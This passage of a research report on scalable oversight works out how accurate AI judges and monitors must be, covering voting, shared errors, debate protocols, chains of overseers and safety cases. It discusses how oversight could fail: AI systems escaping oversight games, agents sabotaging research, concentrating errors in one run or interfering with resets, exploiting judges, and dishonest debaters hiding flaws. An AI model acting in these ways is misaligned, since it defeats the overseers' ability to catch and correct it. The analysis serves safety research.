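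- **Sound voters can agree.** Christiano imagines a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each agent picks among the 100 at random. If agents with good answers can't recognise one another's as good, no vote can reduce the error rate below 1%. Agents carrying out a long plan must also share it. Otherwise, choosing one agent's first move commits the group to that agent, and the others can't take over if it later fails.

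- **No voter is much more capable than the rest.** An adversarial agent that can't win the vote itself may still tip it towards whichever sound proposal has a flaw that the others will miss. A group of three contains at least one such agent about three times as often as a single draw does, so voting could even increase the risk.

- **The step that combines the votes is itself reliable.** Near 50%, a three-way majority multiplies a small advantage over chance by about 1.5. If the combining step reverses the result with probability η, the factor is 1.5 × (1 − 2η), which exceeds 1 only when η is below 1/6. Evans and Schulman (2003) credit this limit to the mathematician John von Neumann. A program that counts identical answers will easily meet it, but a model that has to decide whether two essays reach the same conclusion might not. Even with η at 1%, the final error rate can't fall below about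 1%, however many votes go into it (own calculation).

- **Repeated votes make independent errors.** Every figure in the vote table relies on this, and if the same mistake recurs from vote to vote, even 20,100 votes may not remove it.

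## When a judge must be nearly perfect

A slight advantage is not enough when nothing corrects the judge's mistakes. This happens in long chains, where voting doesn't remove a mistake that all the voters share, and in screening for rare disasters, where one missed output can do the damage before anyone can respond.

### How errors add up over a long chain

Suppose a chain has n steps, each step goes wrong independently with probability e, and any wrong step ruins the result. Then

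chance of success = (1 − e)ⁿ ≈ exp(−n × e)

A judge who is right on 99% of steps gets through 100 steps without a mistake 37% of the time. Raising accuracy to 99.9% increases that success rate to 90%. A gain of 0.9 percentage points therefore more than doubles the success rate, but few oversight studies are large enough to detect a gain that small.

Voting reduces e when errors are independent. But suppose that on 0.1% of steps, each verdict is more likely to be wrong than right. Extra votes on those steps make the wrong answer more likely to win. A 1,000-step chain has a 37% chance of containing no such steps, so its success rate can't exceed 37% however many votes the laboratory collects. The table gives this limit for other cases (own calculations).

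| Share of steps on which most verdicts are wrong | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | almost 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

These figures assume that the hard steps are scattered at random. If they cluster in a few tasks, those tasks will always fail, but more of the others will succeed.

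Average accuracy is a poor guide when judges vote on each step. Suppose judges are 80% accurate on ordinary steps and 10% accurate on the 0.1% that are hard. Method A raises accuracy on ordinary steps to 90%. Method B instead raises accuracy to 90% on half of the hard steps. A improves average accuracy by 10 points and B by 0.04 points. With enough votes on a 1,000-step chain, A leaves the success rate at 37%, while B raises it to 61% (own example). A laboratory planning to use voting should therefore state its smallest worthwhile gain as a reduction in the share of steps on which most verdicts are wrong.

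### Evidence that errors are shared

In the puzzle Checkers Jumping, a player swaps a row of red pieces with a row of blue ones by sliding and jumping. With 13 pieces of each colour, the shortest solution has 195 moves, far fewer than in the million-move Towers of Hanoi puzzle that Meyerson and colleagues solved by voting. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried much the same method on both puzzles, again supplying the strategy and requiring a lead of three votes.

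With this voting rule, OpenAI's o4-mini solved Checkers Jumping in 76% of runs with 11 pieces of each colour, up from 14% without voting. But it solved only 16% with 12 pieces of each colour and none with 13. The model's errors were concentrated on a few hard moves, and on some of these it was wrong more than half the time. Its usual mistake was to drop one red piece from a long row of identical pieces when writing out the new position. In the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, by contrast, its error rate was at most 8% on any move.

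Even a unanimous vote doesn't show that an answer is right. With 17 pieces of each colour, votes from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 agreed on wrong moves so often that Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of initial votes from 17 to 70 to make false agreement less likely.

Changing the information behind each vote worked. In Pushkin and Abbé's method, LEAD, when the initial votes differ, the model forecasts eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one. The forecasts then count as votes on the next move. This raised o4-mini's success rate with 13 pieces from zero to 76%, although it used almost five times as many tokens as ordinary voting. Different models also found different moves hard, so Pushkin and Abbé suggested combining models.

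*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small language models as judges and found that combining different models added little accuracy. The judges saw a reference answer and decided whether answers to questions on mathematics, science and general reasoning were right. The best single judge, Microsoft's Phi-4, scored 89.55%. The best panel of three scored 89.61%, a gain of 0.06 percentage points, and the ten panels tested ranged from 88.82% to 89.61%.

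If the three members of the best panel had made independent errors, their majority vote would have been right about 97% of the time (own calculation). Instead, the majority was wrong almost as often as Phi-4 alone. The 0.06-point gain is also smaller than the standard error of a single accuracy figure in the study, about 0.12 points.

Laddha and colleagues explain the result with a formula for the variance of a panel's error:

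variance ∝ (1/K) × ε × (1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1) × ρ]

K is the number of judges, ε is each judge's error rate, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Three judges cut the variance to a third if ρ is 0, but don't reduce it at all if ρ is 1. A panel of any size reduces variance no more than 1/ρ independent judges would, which is two judges when ρ is 0.5 and about 1.1 when ρ is 0.9 (own calculation).

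Letting the models discuss their verdicts made the results worse. Panels of three judges that criticised one another's verdicts and then revised their own never beat their strongest member alone, and panels of different models scored at least 3.3 points below it. Laddha and colleagues think a confident wrong judge can talk the others out of a correct verdict. However, the study tested discussion among judges, not debate between two advocates before a judge.

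Some of the shared errors may come from the program that decided which answers were correct. Laddha and colleagues acknowledge that it may have misread some unusual formats. When the program is wrong, several judges who are right will all appear to make the same mistake. On the other hand, these judges had reference answers, which an overseer of a more capable system wouldn't have.

### Chains of overseers

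Some researchers hope to use a trusted weak model to oversee a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled each stage as a game between an overseer and a system trying to escape oversight. They rated both sides on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. The attempt succeeds only if every stage does, so the chance of success is

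p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the overseer's chance of winning that stage.

Adding stages narrows the gap in ability at each stage but also adds chances to fail. For example, suppose an overseer wins ten games in eleven against a system of equal general ability, and the final system to be controlled is 800 Elo points more capable. If skill at the game rises point for point with general ability for both overseer and system, a single stage succeeds 9% of the time, two stages 25%, four stages 33% and ten stages 23%. Four is the best number, but the chain still usually fails, even though each stage succeeds 76% of the time. Each stage would have to succeed 97% of the time for the whole chain to succeed 90% of the time. A smaller gain of 5 percentage points per stage would still be useful, raising the chain's success rate by about 10 percentage points (own calculations from Engels and colleagues'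 formula).

Engels and colleagues had language models play four such games, then estimated how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap in general ability, using the best number of stages. The estimated success rates were 9.4% for a simulated AI escape, 10.0% for spotting deliberate backdoors in code, 13.5% for the party game Mafia and 51.7% for debate. Debate's rate is the highest largely because a judge who picks a side at random wins half of all debates, while a random player almost never wins the other games. It is less than 2 points better than a coin flip. In a two-stage chain, each judge would have to be right about 71% of the time just to match a coin flip (own calculation).

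The trend behind the debate figure was more encouraging, since more capable judges did better and more capable debaters were no harder to judge. But the models in the study spanned only 274 points on the public ranking used for their general ability scores (own calculation), so the figures for a 400-point gap are extrapolations. Engels and colleagues also tested only single stages. They warn that in a real chain, what happens at one stage could make errors at the next more or less likely.

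### Sound parts and an unsound whole

Multiplying the stages' success rates assumes that a chain of successful steps produces a good result. Eliezer Yudkowsky disputes that assumption in notes on Christiano's amplification scheme, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published with Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky imagines a huge bureaucracy of decent people who each work for one day, pass messages, and never see what the whole organisation is doing. Together they may carry out a computation that none of them understands, in which case their good intentions can't guide it.

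Yudkowsky's example is a group of people who can each learn algebra in a day but who together are supposed to invent an advanced optimisation method based on calculus. No member could tell whether the group was using the method for good or harmful ends. He concludes that a system of well-intentioned parts can be trusted only under some further assumption, and he doesn't know what assumption Christiano wants to make.

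Christiano replies that, in his view, harmful aims come from particular optimisation pressures. His plan is to start with weak agents free of such pressures, combine them in ways that add capability without introducing them, and repeat. He says he never argued that "a system made of aligned neurons is aligned", and agrees that well-meaning agents could still together carry out a harmful optimisation, in which case the scheme would have failed. He believes the real disagreement is about whether difficult thinking can be broken into pieces, and proposes settling it with experiments on simple tasks.

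Yudkowsky also points out that checking that a system does what somebody wanted is much easier than checking that it does nothing else. Someone can run a program and confirm that it solves a Rubik's Cube without noticing that it also uses the computer's memory to send mobile-phone signals. A judge could be 100% accurate on whether a program solves the cube and still approve a dangerous one. Christiano hopes that a more capable overseer with some insight into the program's author could detect the side effect, and that other techniques could find the situations in which a model is likely to behave badly. He calls both problems hard, and says that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed.

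The two positions have different implications for how much a judge must improve. Christiano expects imperfect agents to "mess up all over the place" and wants a scheme in which this lowers their competence without making them harmful. On his view, a laboratory could accept a modest reduction in ordinary errors but would need to nearly eliminate errors that introduce a harmful aim. If Yudkowsky is right, even perfect verdicts on every step would not be enough, and only evidence about the finished result could show that the scheme works. Christiano has since agreed that these are, to a large extent, real difficulties for his proposal, though he thinks most of them also affect the alternatives.

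### Arguments with an error nobody can find

A debate can go wrong even when the judge makes no mistakes. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described experiments with human debaters and judges in which a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that the opponent had little chance of finding. They called these obfuscated arguments. They had no fix and thought the problem might limit both debate and iterated amplification.

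Suppose a dishonest debater supports a false conclusion with 1,000 subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. The honest debater may challenge only one, so they choose at random and find the false subclaim in an average of one debate in 1,000. In the other 999, the judge correctly rules that the challenged subclaim is true, and the dishonest debater wins (own example). A more accurate judge would make no difference, because the judge already rules correctly on every challenged subclaim.

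*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives the example of testing whether a large number is prime. A dishonest debater can make thousands of claims, each saying that the number has no factors in a particular range. Quick tests can prove that the number is not prime without revealing its factors, so both debaters may know that one of these claims is false. But to find out which one, they would have to factor the number, which can take impossibly long.

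The paper proposes a different kind of debate, in which one AI system, the prover, breaks the argument into subclaims and another, the estimator, assigns a probability to each. The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. In the example with 1,000 subclaims, it can give each a probability of 99.9%, which implies that about one is false, so the argument doesn't establish its conclusion. A prover who can't tell which subclaim is false can't show that any particular estimate is badly wrong. The aim is to set the rewards so that a prover who obfuscates loses.

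This requires stability, meaning that small errors in the probabilities don't change the final answer. An argument that needs all 1,000 of its subclaims to be true is not stable. If the subclaims are independent, lowering the probability of each from 100% to 99.9% lowers the probability that all are true from 100% to 37% (own calculation). The proof addresses this by keeping the errors tiny. With q subclaims, the estimator's probability is off by at most 1/q² if the prover obfuscates again in the next round, so q errors of that size add up to at most 1/q. For 1,000 subclaims, that is at most one in a million for each and 0.1% in total (own calculation).

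### How much judge error a debate safety case tolerates

A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that people can safely use a system in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlined one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. A company would have to show four things:

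1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as it can.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. The share stays below a limit, ε, while the agent is in use, because the company keeps training it.
4. An agent with an error rate of ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The judge matters mainly for the second claim. Buhl and colleagues expect random judging errors to average out during training, so they don't require a judge who is right every time. But systematic errors, such as falling for an appeal to emotion, must stay below some limit. They say it is a challenge to know what level is "low enough", and they don't specify a number.

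They suggest measuring people's systematic errors in subjects such as mathematics, where the right answer is known, but warn that the results may not carry over to other subjects. Because people can't judge enough debates, the sketch also relies on a model that imitates human judges. If people are systematically wrong on 1% of the questions that decide debates, and the model systematically disagrees with them on another 1%, the combined error rate could reach 2% (own example).

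Prover–estimator debate, the main example Buhl and colleagues use, also has a weakness that accurate verdicts won't fix. A prover can define a word differently from one subclaim to the next. Judges who see only one subclaim at a time may correctly accept each of them, even though the subclaims together support a false conclusion. Buhl and colleagues hope to combine the protocol with others that penalize such inconsistency. They also say the safety case as a whole is not strong with current techniques.

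*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that alignment safety cases have tended to justify a system after developers have built it, whereas safety-critical industries use safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. A company following those industries would start from the harm it must prevent and work back to the error rate it can allow.

### Ten dangerous outputs in a million

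Suppose a model produces a million outputs, ten of which are dangerous, and a laboratory wants less than a 1% chance of letting any of them through. If the judge misses each dangerous output independently with probability m, then

chance of at least one miss = 1 − (1 − m)¹⁰

For the chance of a disaster to be below 1% in this case, the miss rate m must be about 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, the allowable miss rate is the acceptable chance of a disaster divided by the number of dangerous outputs. Overall accuracy is almost no help in determining whether a judge meets this standard (own calculations, assuming no false alarms).

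| Dangerous outputs missed | Chance of missing at least one of the ten | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 99.999% |
| 10% | 65% | 99.9999% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 99.99999% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 99.999999% |

Cutting the miss rate from 10% to 0.1% reduces the chance of a disaster from 65% to 1% but improves accuracy by only about 0.0001 percentage points. J reflects the first part of this improvement better, rising by 0.09 when the miss rate falls from 10% to 1%. But it rises by only another 0.009 when the miss rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the step that meets the laboratory's target.

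A judge that catches 99.9% of dangerous outputs will probably also flag some harmless ones. If it flags 1% of the harmless outputs, people must review about 10,000 false alarms to find ten dangerous outputs, which takes more than 800 hours at five minutes each. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, reviewing the false alarms takes about 83 hours (own calculations).

The people who review flagged outputs can also make mistakes. When the false-alarm rate is 1%, only about one in 1,000 of the outputs they see is dangerous, so they may get used to clicking "harmless". To keep the total miss rate at 0.1%, the laboratory could allow the automatic screen to miss 0.05% and the reviewers another 0.05%, but both standards would be very hard to meet.

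A second screen helps if its errors are independent of the first's. Two screens that each miss 3% of dangerous outputs would together miss 0.09%, but would raise nearly twice as many false alarms. If 1% of dangerous outputs get past every available screen, though, the chance of missing at least one of the ten can't fall below 9.6%, however many screens the laboratory adds (own calculations). The share that gets past every screen could be much larger if the model has learned to exploit its judge.

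It is also hard to show that a judge is this good. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 0.1%, a laboratory would need to test the judge on about 3,000 dangerous outputs and find no misses (own calculation). Those outputs would also have to resemble the ones the model would really produce. A typical oversight experiment has a few hundred questions, which can be enough to show that a judge falls short of this standard but is too few to show that it meets it.

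Even a 1% risk may be too high if the laboratory takes it repeatedly. Engels and colleagues point out that when any failure would be permanent, the chance of avoiding failure shrinks exponentially with each repetition. At a 1% risk per million outputs, that chance falls to half after 69 million outputs. If the model produces a million outputs a day, the chance of at least one miss within a year is about 97% (own calculations). For comparison, Engels and colleagues cite American standards that require fewer than one aircraft fatality per 100,000 hours and less than one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of operation.

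### Why low-stakes training tolerates some errors

Many uses of a judge are not like this. In 2021, Christiano distinguished low-stakes settings, where a few decisions can't do much damage, from high-stakes ones, where they can. In Buhl and colleagues' version, a setting is low-stakes if ρ × k is small compared with everything at stake, where ρ is the most harm a single decision can do and k is the number of decisions the system makes before the developers retrain it.

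Suppose the worst mistake a coding assistant can make costs $200 to repair, and its developer retrains it after every 1,000 decisions. Its mistakes can then cost at most $200,000 before retraining starts to correct them, and in practice far less, because most decisions won't be that bad (own example). But if a single decision could let the assistant copy itself out of the developer's control, frequent retraining would offer little protection.

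In the safety case, Buhl and colleagues apply this idea by defining Z as the number of bad actions it would take to cause an unacceptable outcome. They assume every error is as harmful as it could be. The table shows the error rate that would keep the chance of Z or more bad actions below 1% when an agent takes 10,000 actions (own calculations, assuming independent errors).

| Bad actions needed for disaster (Z) | Highest tolerable error rate |
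|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 0.04% |
| 100 | 0.8% |

If a disaster takes ten bad actions instead of one, the agent's tolerable error rate is about 400 times higher. It may therefore be easier to change the setting than to improve the judge. In the sketch, the agent works in a data centre with no outside connection for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends back only a research paper. The company then resets the data centre and uses the paper only if it survives several separate debates.

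The independence assumption matters a great deal because an agent could concentrate its errors in one run. An agent with an average error rate of 0.04% would make about 400 errors over 100 runs of 10,000 actions. Spread evenly, that is four per run, but an agent that made them all in one run would far exceed a threshold of ten (own example). Resetting the data centre makes it harder for the agent to coordinate its errors across runs. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the reset, and that separate runs might coordinate without communicating because they use the same underlying system.

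They also say that their argument fails in high-stakes settings. Continued training can't correct a mistake that has already caused a disaster, and a model that behaves well in training may behave differently when it has a real chance to do harm. They hope that judges could check many candidate actions before the system carries any out, and that people may be less likely to miss more serious errors. Nobody has shown that either would reduce the risk enough.

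Still, the reply is good for most training, where scattered errors in the rewards partly cancel. A lab that demanded a 0.1% error rate from every judge used in training would reject judges that could have improved its model.

### Working out which case applies

Four tests help to show whether a small gain could be enough or whether the judge must be nearly perfect:

1. **Count the wrong verdicts needed to cause harm that nobody can undo.** If one is enough, estimate how many dangerous outputs the judge will see over the whole period of use, then divide the acceptable chance of disaster by that number to get the allowable miss rate. If it would take dozens, and the developers would notice in time to retrain, a much higher error rate may be safe.

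2. **Find out what happens after a mistake.** Plant errors in a chain and count how many later steps catch and repair. If a later check, such as running the finished program, repairs 90% of errors, a judge with 99% accuracy per step gets through 100 steps 90% of the time instead of 37% (own calculation).

3. **Measure the errors that voting can't remove.** Collect many verdicts on each of a large sample of steps with known answers, using different judges and different ways of presenting the step. Multiply the share of steps on which most verdicts are wrong by the number of steps in the real task. If the result is below 0.1, voting could make the chain succeed at least 90% of the time. If it is above 1, the chain will fail more than 60% of the time regardless of the number of votes (own calculations).

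4. **Test complete chains as well as single steps.** If 29 chains in a row reach a known correct result, the laboratory can be 95% confident that the success rate is at least 90%. To reach the same conclusion for 1,000-step chains from single steps, it would need to test about 28,000 of them and find none on which most verdicts were wrong (own calculations). Complete chains also reveal obfuscated arguments and parts that don't fit together. If they fail much more often than the error rate on single steps predicts, making the judge more accurate on each step is unlikely to solve the problem.

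## Setting the required gain from the cost of judging

When scattered mistakes do no lasting harm, a laboratory can trade the accuracy of each verdict against the number it can afford. The smallest worthwhile gain in accuracy then depends on what a verdict costs under each method. If the new method is cheaper, the required gain can be zero or negative.

### Accuracy for a given amount of human time

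Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argues that the more central case is an AI that takes a great many actions, any one of which a person would eventually understand, but only after more investigation than is practical. For example, a coding agent submits a change to a program, and a reviewer must rate it and check that it doesn't add a security hole. The reviewer might well find the hole in a week, but has only minutes because there are thousands of changes to review. He thinks people usually picture the wrong situation, in which an AI's actions are too subtle for anyone to understand.

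A laboratory in this position has to decide how much human time to spend on each action. According to Shlegeris, the point of scalable oversight is to get better verdicts in that time, or equally good verdicts in less. Suppose debate leaves reviewers' accuracy at 70% but cuts each review from ten minutes to five. The same staff can then review twice as many changes, but a study that measured only accuracy would report no gain (own example).

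Shlegeris concedes that some actions could be too subtle to check even with an AI project's whole budget, and for those it makes no difference whether oversight is unaffordable or impossible. He expects much of the risk to come from early systems that aren't much smarter than people, where the practical budget is the tighter limit. Obfuscated arguments are a harder problem for his view, because extra time may not help anyone find the flaw.

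### A break-even rule for independent verdicts

When a laboratory combines independent votes on the same question, the number it needs is roughly proportional to 1/(2p − 1)², where p is the judge's accuracy. If each verdict costs c, a reliable decision costs about c/(2p − 1)². A new protocol with accuracy p′ and cost c′ therefore wins when

(2p′ − 1)² / c′ > (2p − 1)² / c

Writing r for the price ratio c′/c, this becomes

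required gain = (√r − 1) × (p − ½)

This rule and the figures below are this report's own calculations. The table gives the required gain for a protocol that costs three times as much per verdict. The last column uses the voting formula without the near-chance approximation, so (2p − 1) × ln(p/(1 − p)) replaces (2p − 1)².

| Baseline accuracy | Required gain, squared rule | Required gain, fuller formula |
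|---|---|---|
| 52% | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 60% | 7.3 points | 7.1 points |
| 75% | 18.3 points | 14.1 points |
| 90% | Impossible | 9.5 points |

The squared rule works well for judge accuracies up to about 60% but is too strict for good judges. For judges already above 79%, it wrongly implies that no protocol could justify tripling the price, because it underestimates how many votes a judge who is almost never wrong would save.

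If the new protocol is cheaper, r is below 1 and the required gain is negative. A protocol that costs half as much could be 2.9 points less accurate than a 60% baseline and still break even.

Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, give the squared rule a firmer footing. They studied online workers who label images and the like for a fixed fee per answer, with each worker's errors independent and every task equally hard. To bring the error rate down to ε, an employer must buy a number of answers per task proportional to

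(1/q) × log(1/ε), where q is the average of (2p − 1)² across workers

Because q averages the squares, it depends on how accuracy varies between judges. If every worker is right 60% of the time, q is 0.04. If a fifth of the workers are always right and the rest guess, average accuracy is still 60% but q is 0.2, so the employer needs about a fifth as many answers (own calculation). This saving requires identifying the good workers, which Karger and colleagues do by comparing each worker's answers with other workers' answers. A protocol that greatly helps a few judges can therefore be worth more than one that helps every judge slightly, even if average accuracy is the same.

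The rule also assumes that the laboratory would otherwise spend the money on more verdicts made the old way. Giving each judge more time might be a better use of the money. Shlegeris calls for research on how the quality of human oversight changes with the resources put into it. Without such measurements, the strongest baseline at a given price is unknown.

### When the benefit grows only in proportion

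The squared rule applies to repeated votes on one question. Other uses need other rules (own calculations).

| Use of the verdicts | Required gain |
|---|---|
| Repeated votes on each step of a chain | (√r − 1) × (p − ½) |
| Rewards for training, or one verdict each on more questions than the budget covers | (r − 1) × (p − ½) |
| One verdict on a decision that somebody will judge anyway | Extra cost per verdict ÷ harm from a wrong verdict |

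Suppose a laboratory has more two-choice questions than it can afford to judge, and settles the rest by guessing. A judge with accuracy p then adds an average of p − ½ correct decisions per verdict. If a new judge costs three times as much per verdict, it must be 4 percentage points more accurate than a 52% baseline to add as many correct decisions for the same money, and 20 points more accurate than a 60% baseline. Above a baseline of about 67%, no gain is enough, because even a perfect judge would add fewer correct decisions than three times as many verdicts from the old one.

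This proportional rule roughly holds for training rewards, because learning speed in Rad and colleagues' equation is proportional to J. GRPO's division by the standard deviation lowers the 20 points to about 16 late in training. The equation leaves out random variation in the updates. If that variation forces the laboratory to take smaller steps, the number of verdicts needed scales more like 1/J², and the squared rule is more accurate.

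For a single decision, the required gain does not depend on the baseline's accuracy. Rahman and colleagues paid people about $16 an hour during recruitment, so one of their 11-minute debates would use about $2.90 of a judge's time. If a wrong verdict does $100 of harm and the alternative is an immediate answer, debate must raise accuracy by 2.9 percentage points to cover that cost. If the harm is $10,000, a gain of 0.03 points is enough (own calculations). Consultancy also took about 11 minutes, so replacing it with debate adds no judge time and requires only enough gain to cover the extra computation.

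The choice between the rules can reverse a decision. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged debates about little-known scientific and technological developments. Among those who judged the specific claim under debate, 61.3% were right after the debate. Those who reported at least 85% confidence were right 75.0% of the time, but they supplied only 27.6% of the verdicts. Discarding the rest would make each usable verdict cost 3.6 times as much. The squared rule then requires a gain of 10.2 points and the proportional rule requires 29.6, so the actual gain of 13.7 is enough under the squared rule but not the proportional one (own calculations). Filtering by confidence could be worthwhile in a voting scheme, provided the confident verdicts don't all fall on the easy questions.

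### More votes cannot correct a shared error

The break-even rule assumes that judges make independent errors. When judges share errors, someone following the rule can reject a protocol that is the only way to reach the right answer.

Suppose judges are right 90% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and 15% of the time on the rest, for an average accuracy of 75%. A new protocol costs three times as much and raises accuracy on the hard questions to 60%, with no change on the others, so the average rises to 84%. That 9-point gain is well below the 14 to 18 points in the table. Yet with 27 votes per question, the old protocol gets 80% of questions right, and more votes would not raise that figure. For the same money, the new protocol with 9 votes per question gets 94.6% right (own example).

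Adding more votes from similar models has helped little in practice. The best panel in Laddha and colleagues' study gained 0.06 points but used three times the computation of a single judge, or more than 3,000 extra model calls for each error it removed (own calculation). Averaging eight votes per answer didn't stop the solver from exploiting the judge in Kenton and colleagues' baseline.

Carro and colleagues found no significant improvement when they enlarged panels of language-model judges from three to seven. With simple voting, for instance, accuracy went from 53.8% to 56.3%. But this is a poor test of whether ordinary judges share errors, because the researchers had told some judges to hold a true belief about the topic and others a false one, and half the panels had a majority with the false belief.

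Their human judges did better. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% after. Most of that gain came from the debates, since individuals were right 61.3% of the time afterwards. If three people had that accuracy and made independent errors, their majority would be right about 67% of the time (own calculation). There were too few groups to show whether the shortfall from 67% is real. Votes weighted by confidence were right 65.3% of the time.

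Before using the break-even rule, a laboratory should check that the majority verdict keeps getting more accurate as it adds votes. Once accuracy stops rising, the price of the old judge's verdicts no longer matters, because buying more of them won't raise it further.

### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

In training, the same trade-off is between many unreliable labels and fewer reliable ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied it on questions with two possible answers. They trained Llama-3 8B, a mid-sized language model, first on weak labels from a much smaller model and then on correct labels. Using an invented currency, they priced a correct label at $1 and a weak one at 10 cents.

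The best plan was to buy only weak labels on a budget of $64 or less, a mixture of weak and correct labels between about $256 and $512, and only correct labels at $1,024 or more. At $257, the best mixture had about nine weak labels for every correct one, which splits the money almost equally (own calculation). So the value of a more accurate label depends on how many labels a laboratory can already afford, which the break-even rule does not account for.

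Larger models needed fewer labels. On MMLU, 1,024 correct labels did not reliably elicit Llama-3 8B's knowledge, while 256 elicited most of the 70-billion-parameter version's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten examples, the minimum for OpenAI's training service. Mallen and Belrose found no budget at which buying weak labels would have been better for this model.

The weak labels in the MMLU experiment were 70.2% accurate. By the proportional rule, ten of them are worth about four correct labels and cost the same as one (own calculation), so the rule favors the weak labels, which is the wrong choice for GPT-4o-mini. One likely reason is that a capable model needs only a few examples to learn what the task is. Another is that a weak model's mistakes follow patterns, which the model trained on them can learn, so the mistakes don't average out. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

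This is early evidence for Shlegeris's suggestion that laboratories may train powerful models on far fewer and far more expensive labels than they use now. If they do, they could afford a protocol that costs much more per verdict. Mallen and Belrose call their evidence on model size weak. They also had no benchmark reliable enough to study accuracy above 99%, and they are unsure how well their tasks represent work that challenges human experts.

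Later studies of reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers people prefer, also show that adding more cheap labels eventually helps little. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to a starting set barely improved a model. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 290,000 carefully selected comparisons beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Each comparison took a person between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost $0.10 to $0.70.

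Cheap labels still helped where good ones were scarce. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) trained a small classifier on 500 human labels and used it to label a much larger dataset. The result was as good as training directly on somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 human labels. The hundredfold increase in the number of labels was therefore worth only a two- to fivefold increase in human labels.

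*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) makes a similar distinction. When people supply the labels, it recommends putting more effort into each comparison, such as by having them pick the best of a larger set of answers. When models supply labels cheaply, it recommends collecting more comparisons. A laboratory can also plan a mixture from the start, as *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) does by dividing a fixed budget between true outcomes and cheaper preference judgements. None of these studies tested debate, and most measured agreement with human preferences instead of correct verdicts, so they are better evidence for the shape of the trade-off than for where a debate protocol would fall on it.

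### How little of a debate a judge might have to read

Theory gives us a reason to hope that debate could make judging much less work. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly. The judge may read these bits from the original input or from the transcript.

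Their main technique is cross-examination. One debater, Alice, carries out a whole computation and writes down the result of every elementary operation. The other, Bob, points to one operation that he says is wrong. The judge reads where Bob is pointing, then checks that operation's two inputs and its output. For a computation with m operations, the number of bits read is at most

log₂(m) + 3

A judge could therefore settle a dispute over a billion operations by reading 33 bits (own calculation). Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for an input of length n, a number of queries proportional to log n is enough for every problem that debate can efficiently decide. These are roughly the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. They also prove that any problem whose answer depends on every bit of the input needs at least about log₂(n) queries.

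For a million-bit input, they put the theoretical minimum at around 20 queries. The guaranteed maximum is higher. If checking the debate takes n² operations, for example, their formula allows up to 43 queries (own calculation). Both figures are tiny compared with the million bits in the input.

In terms of the break-even rule, this is an argument for a price ratio far below 1, but it leaves out three things a laboratory would need to know before relying on it.

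The judge in the theory never makes a mistake. If a judge misreads 1% of bits and any misreading spoils the final answer, the answer after 20 queries is right 82% of the time. Having three people read each bit and taking the majority raises this to 99.4%, if their errors are independent. If each check is a difficult judgement that people get right only 60% of the time, reaching 99% overall takes about 1,900 verdicts, compared with 450 at 70% accuracy (own calculations). So even with very few queries, the judge's accuracy has a large effect on the number of verdicts needed. Human errors also aren't random. Of the 196 written responses from Liu and colleagues' debates with one manipulative side, 62% accompanied a verdict for the manipulator.

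The count also doesn't reflect how long each query takes. Checking one logical operation takes seconds, but 20 queries would take almost four hours if each were a judgement as long as one of the COVID-19 debates.

The debaters have unlimited ability and can write as much as they like. Alice must produce a record of the entire computation, and Bob must find the error in it, which an honest debater can't do when the argument is obfuscated. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list weaker debaters, questions about human values and tests with real language models as open problems.

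### Delay and the cost of running the debaters

The price of a verdict includes more than the judge's time:

cost per verdict = judge's time × wage + computation + delay × cost of waiting

Shlegeris distinguishes having too few verdicts from getting them too late. When people must review an AI agent's risky actions before it takes them, the agent sits idle until they finish. Late verdicts also make training less effective. Elasky and colleagues explain that laboratories usually collect human labels separately from training, so the labels may describe answers from an outdated version of the model by the time they arrive. The labelling for *Skywork-Reward-V2* took about nine months.

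Collecting votes in parallel shortens the wait but requires more votes. With a judge who is right 60% of the time and a million-step task, collecting votes one at a time and stopping once one answer has a big enough lead takes about 200 votes per step. Collecting them all at once takes more than three times as many for the same reliability (own calculation). Higher pay can also shorten the wait. Karger and colleagues cite research in which paying online workers more brought faster answers but not better ones.

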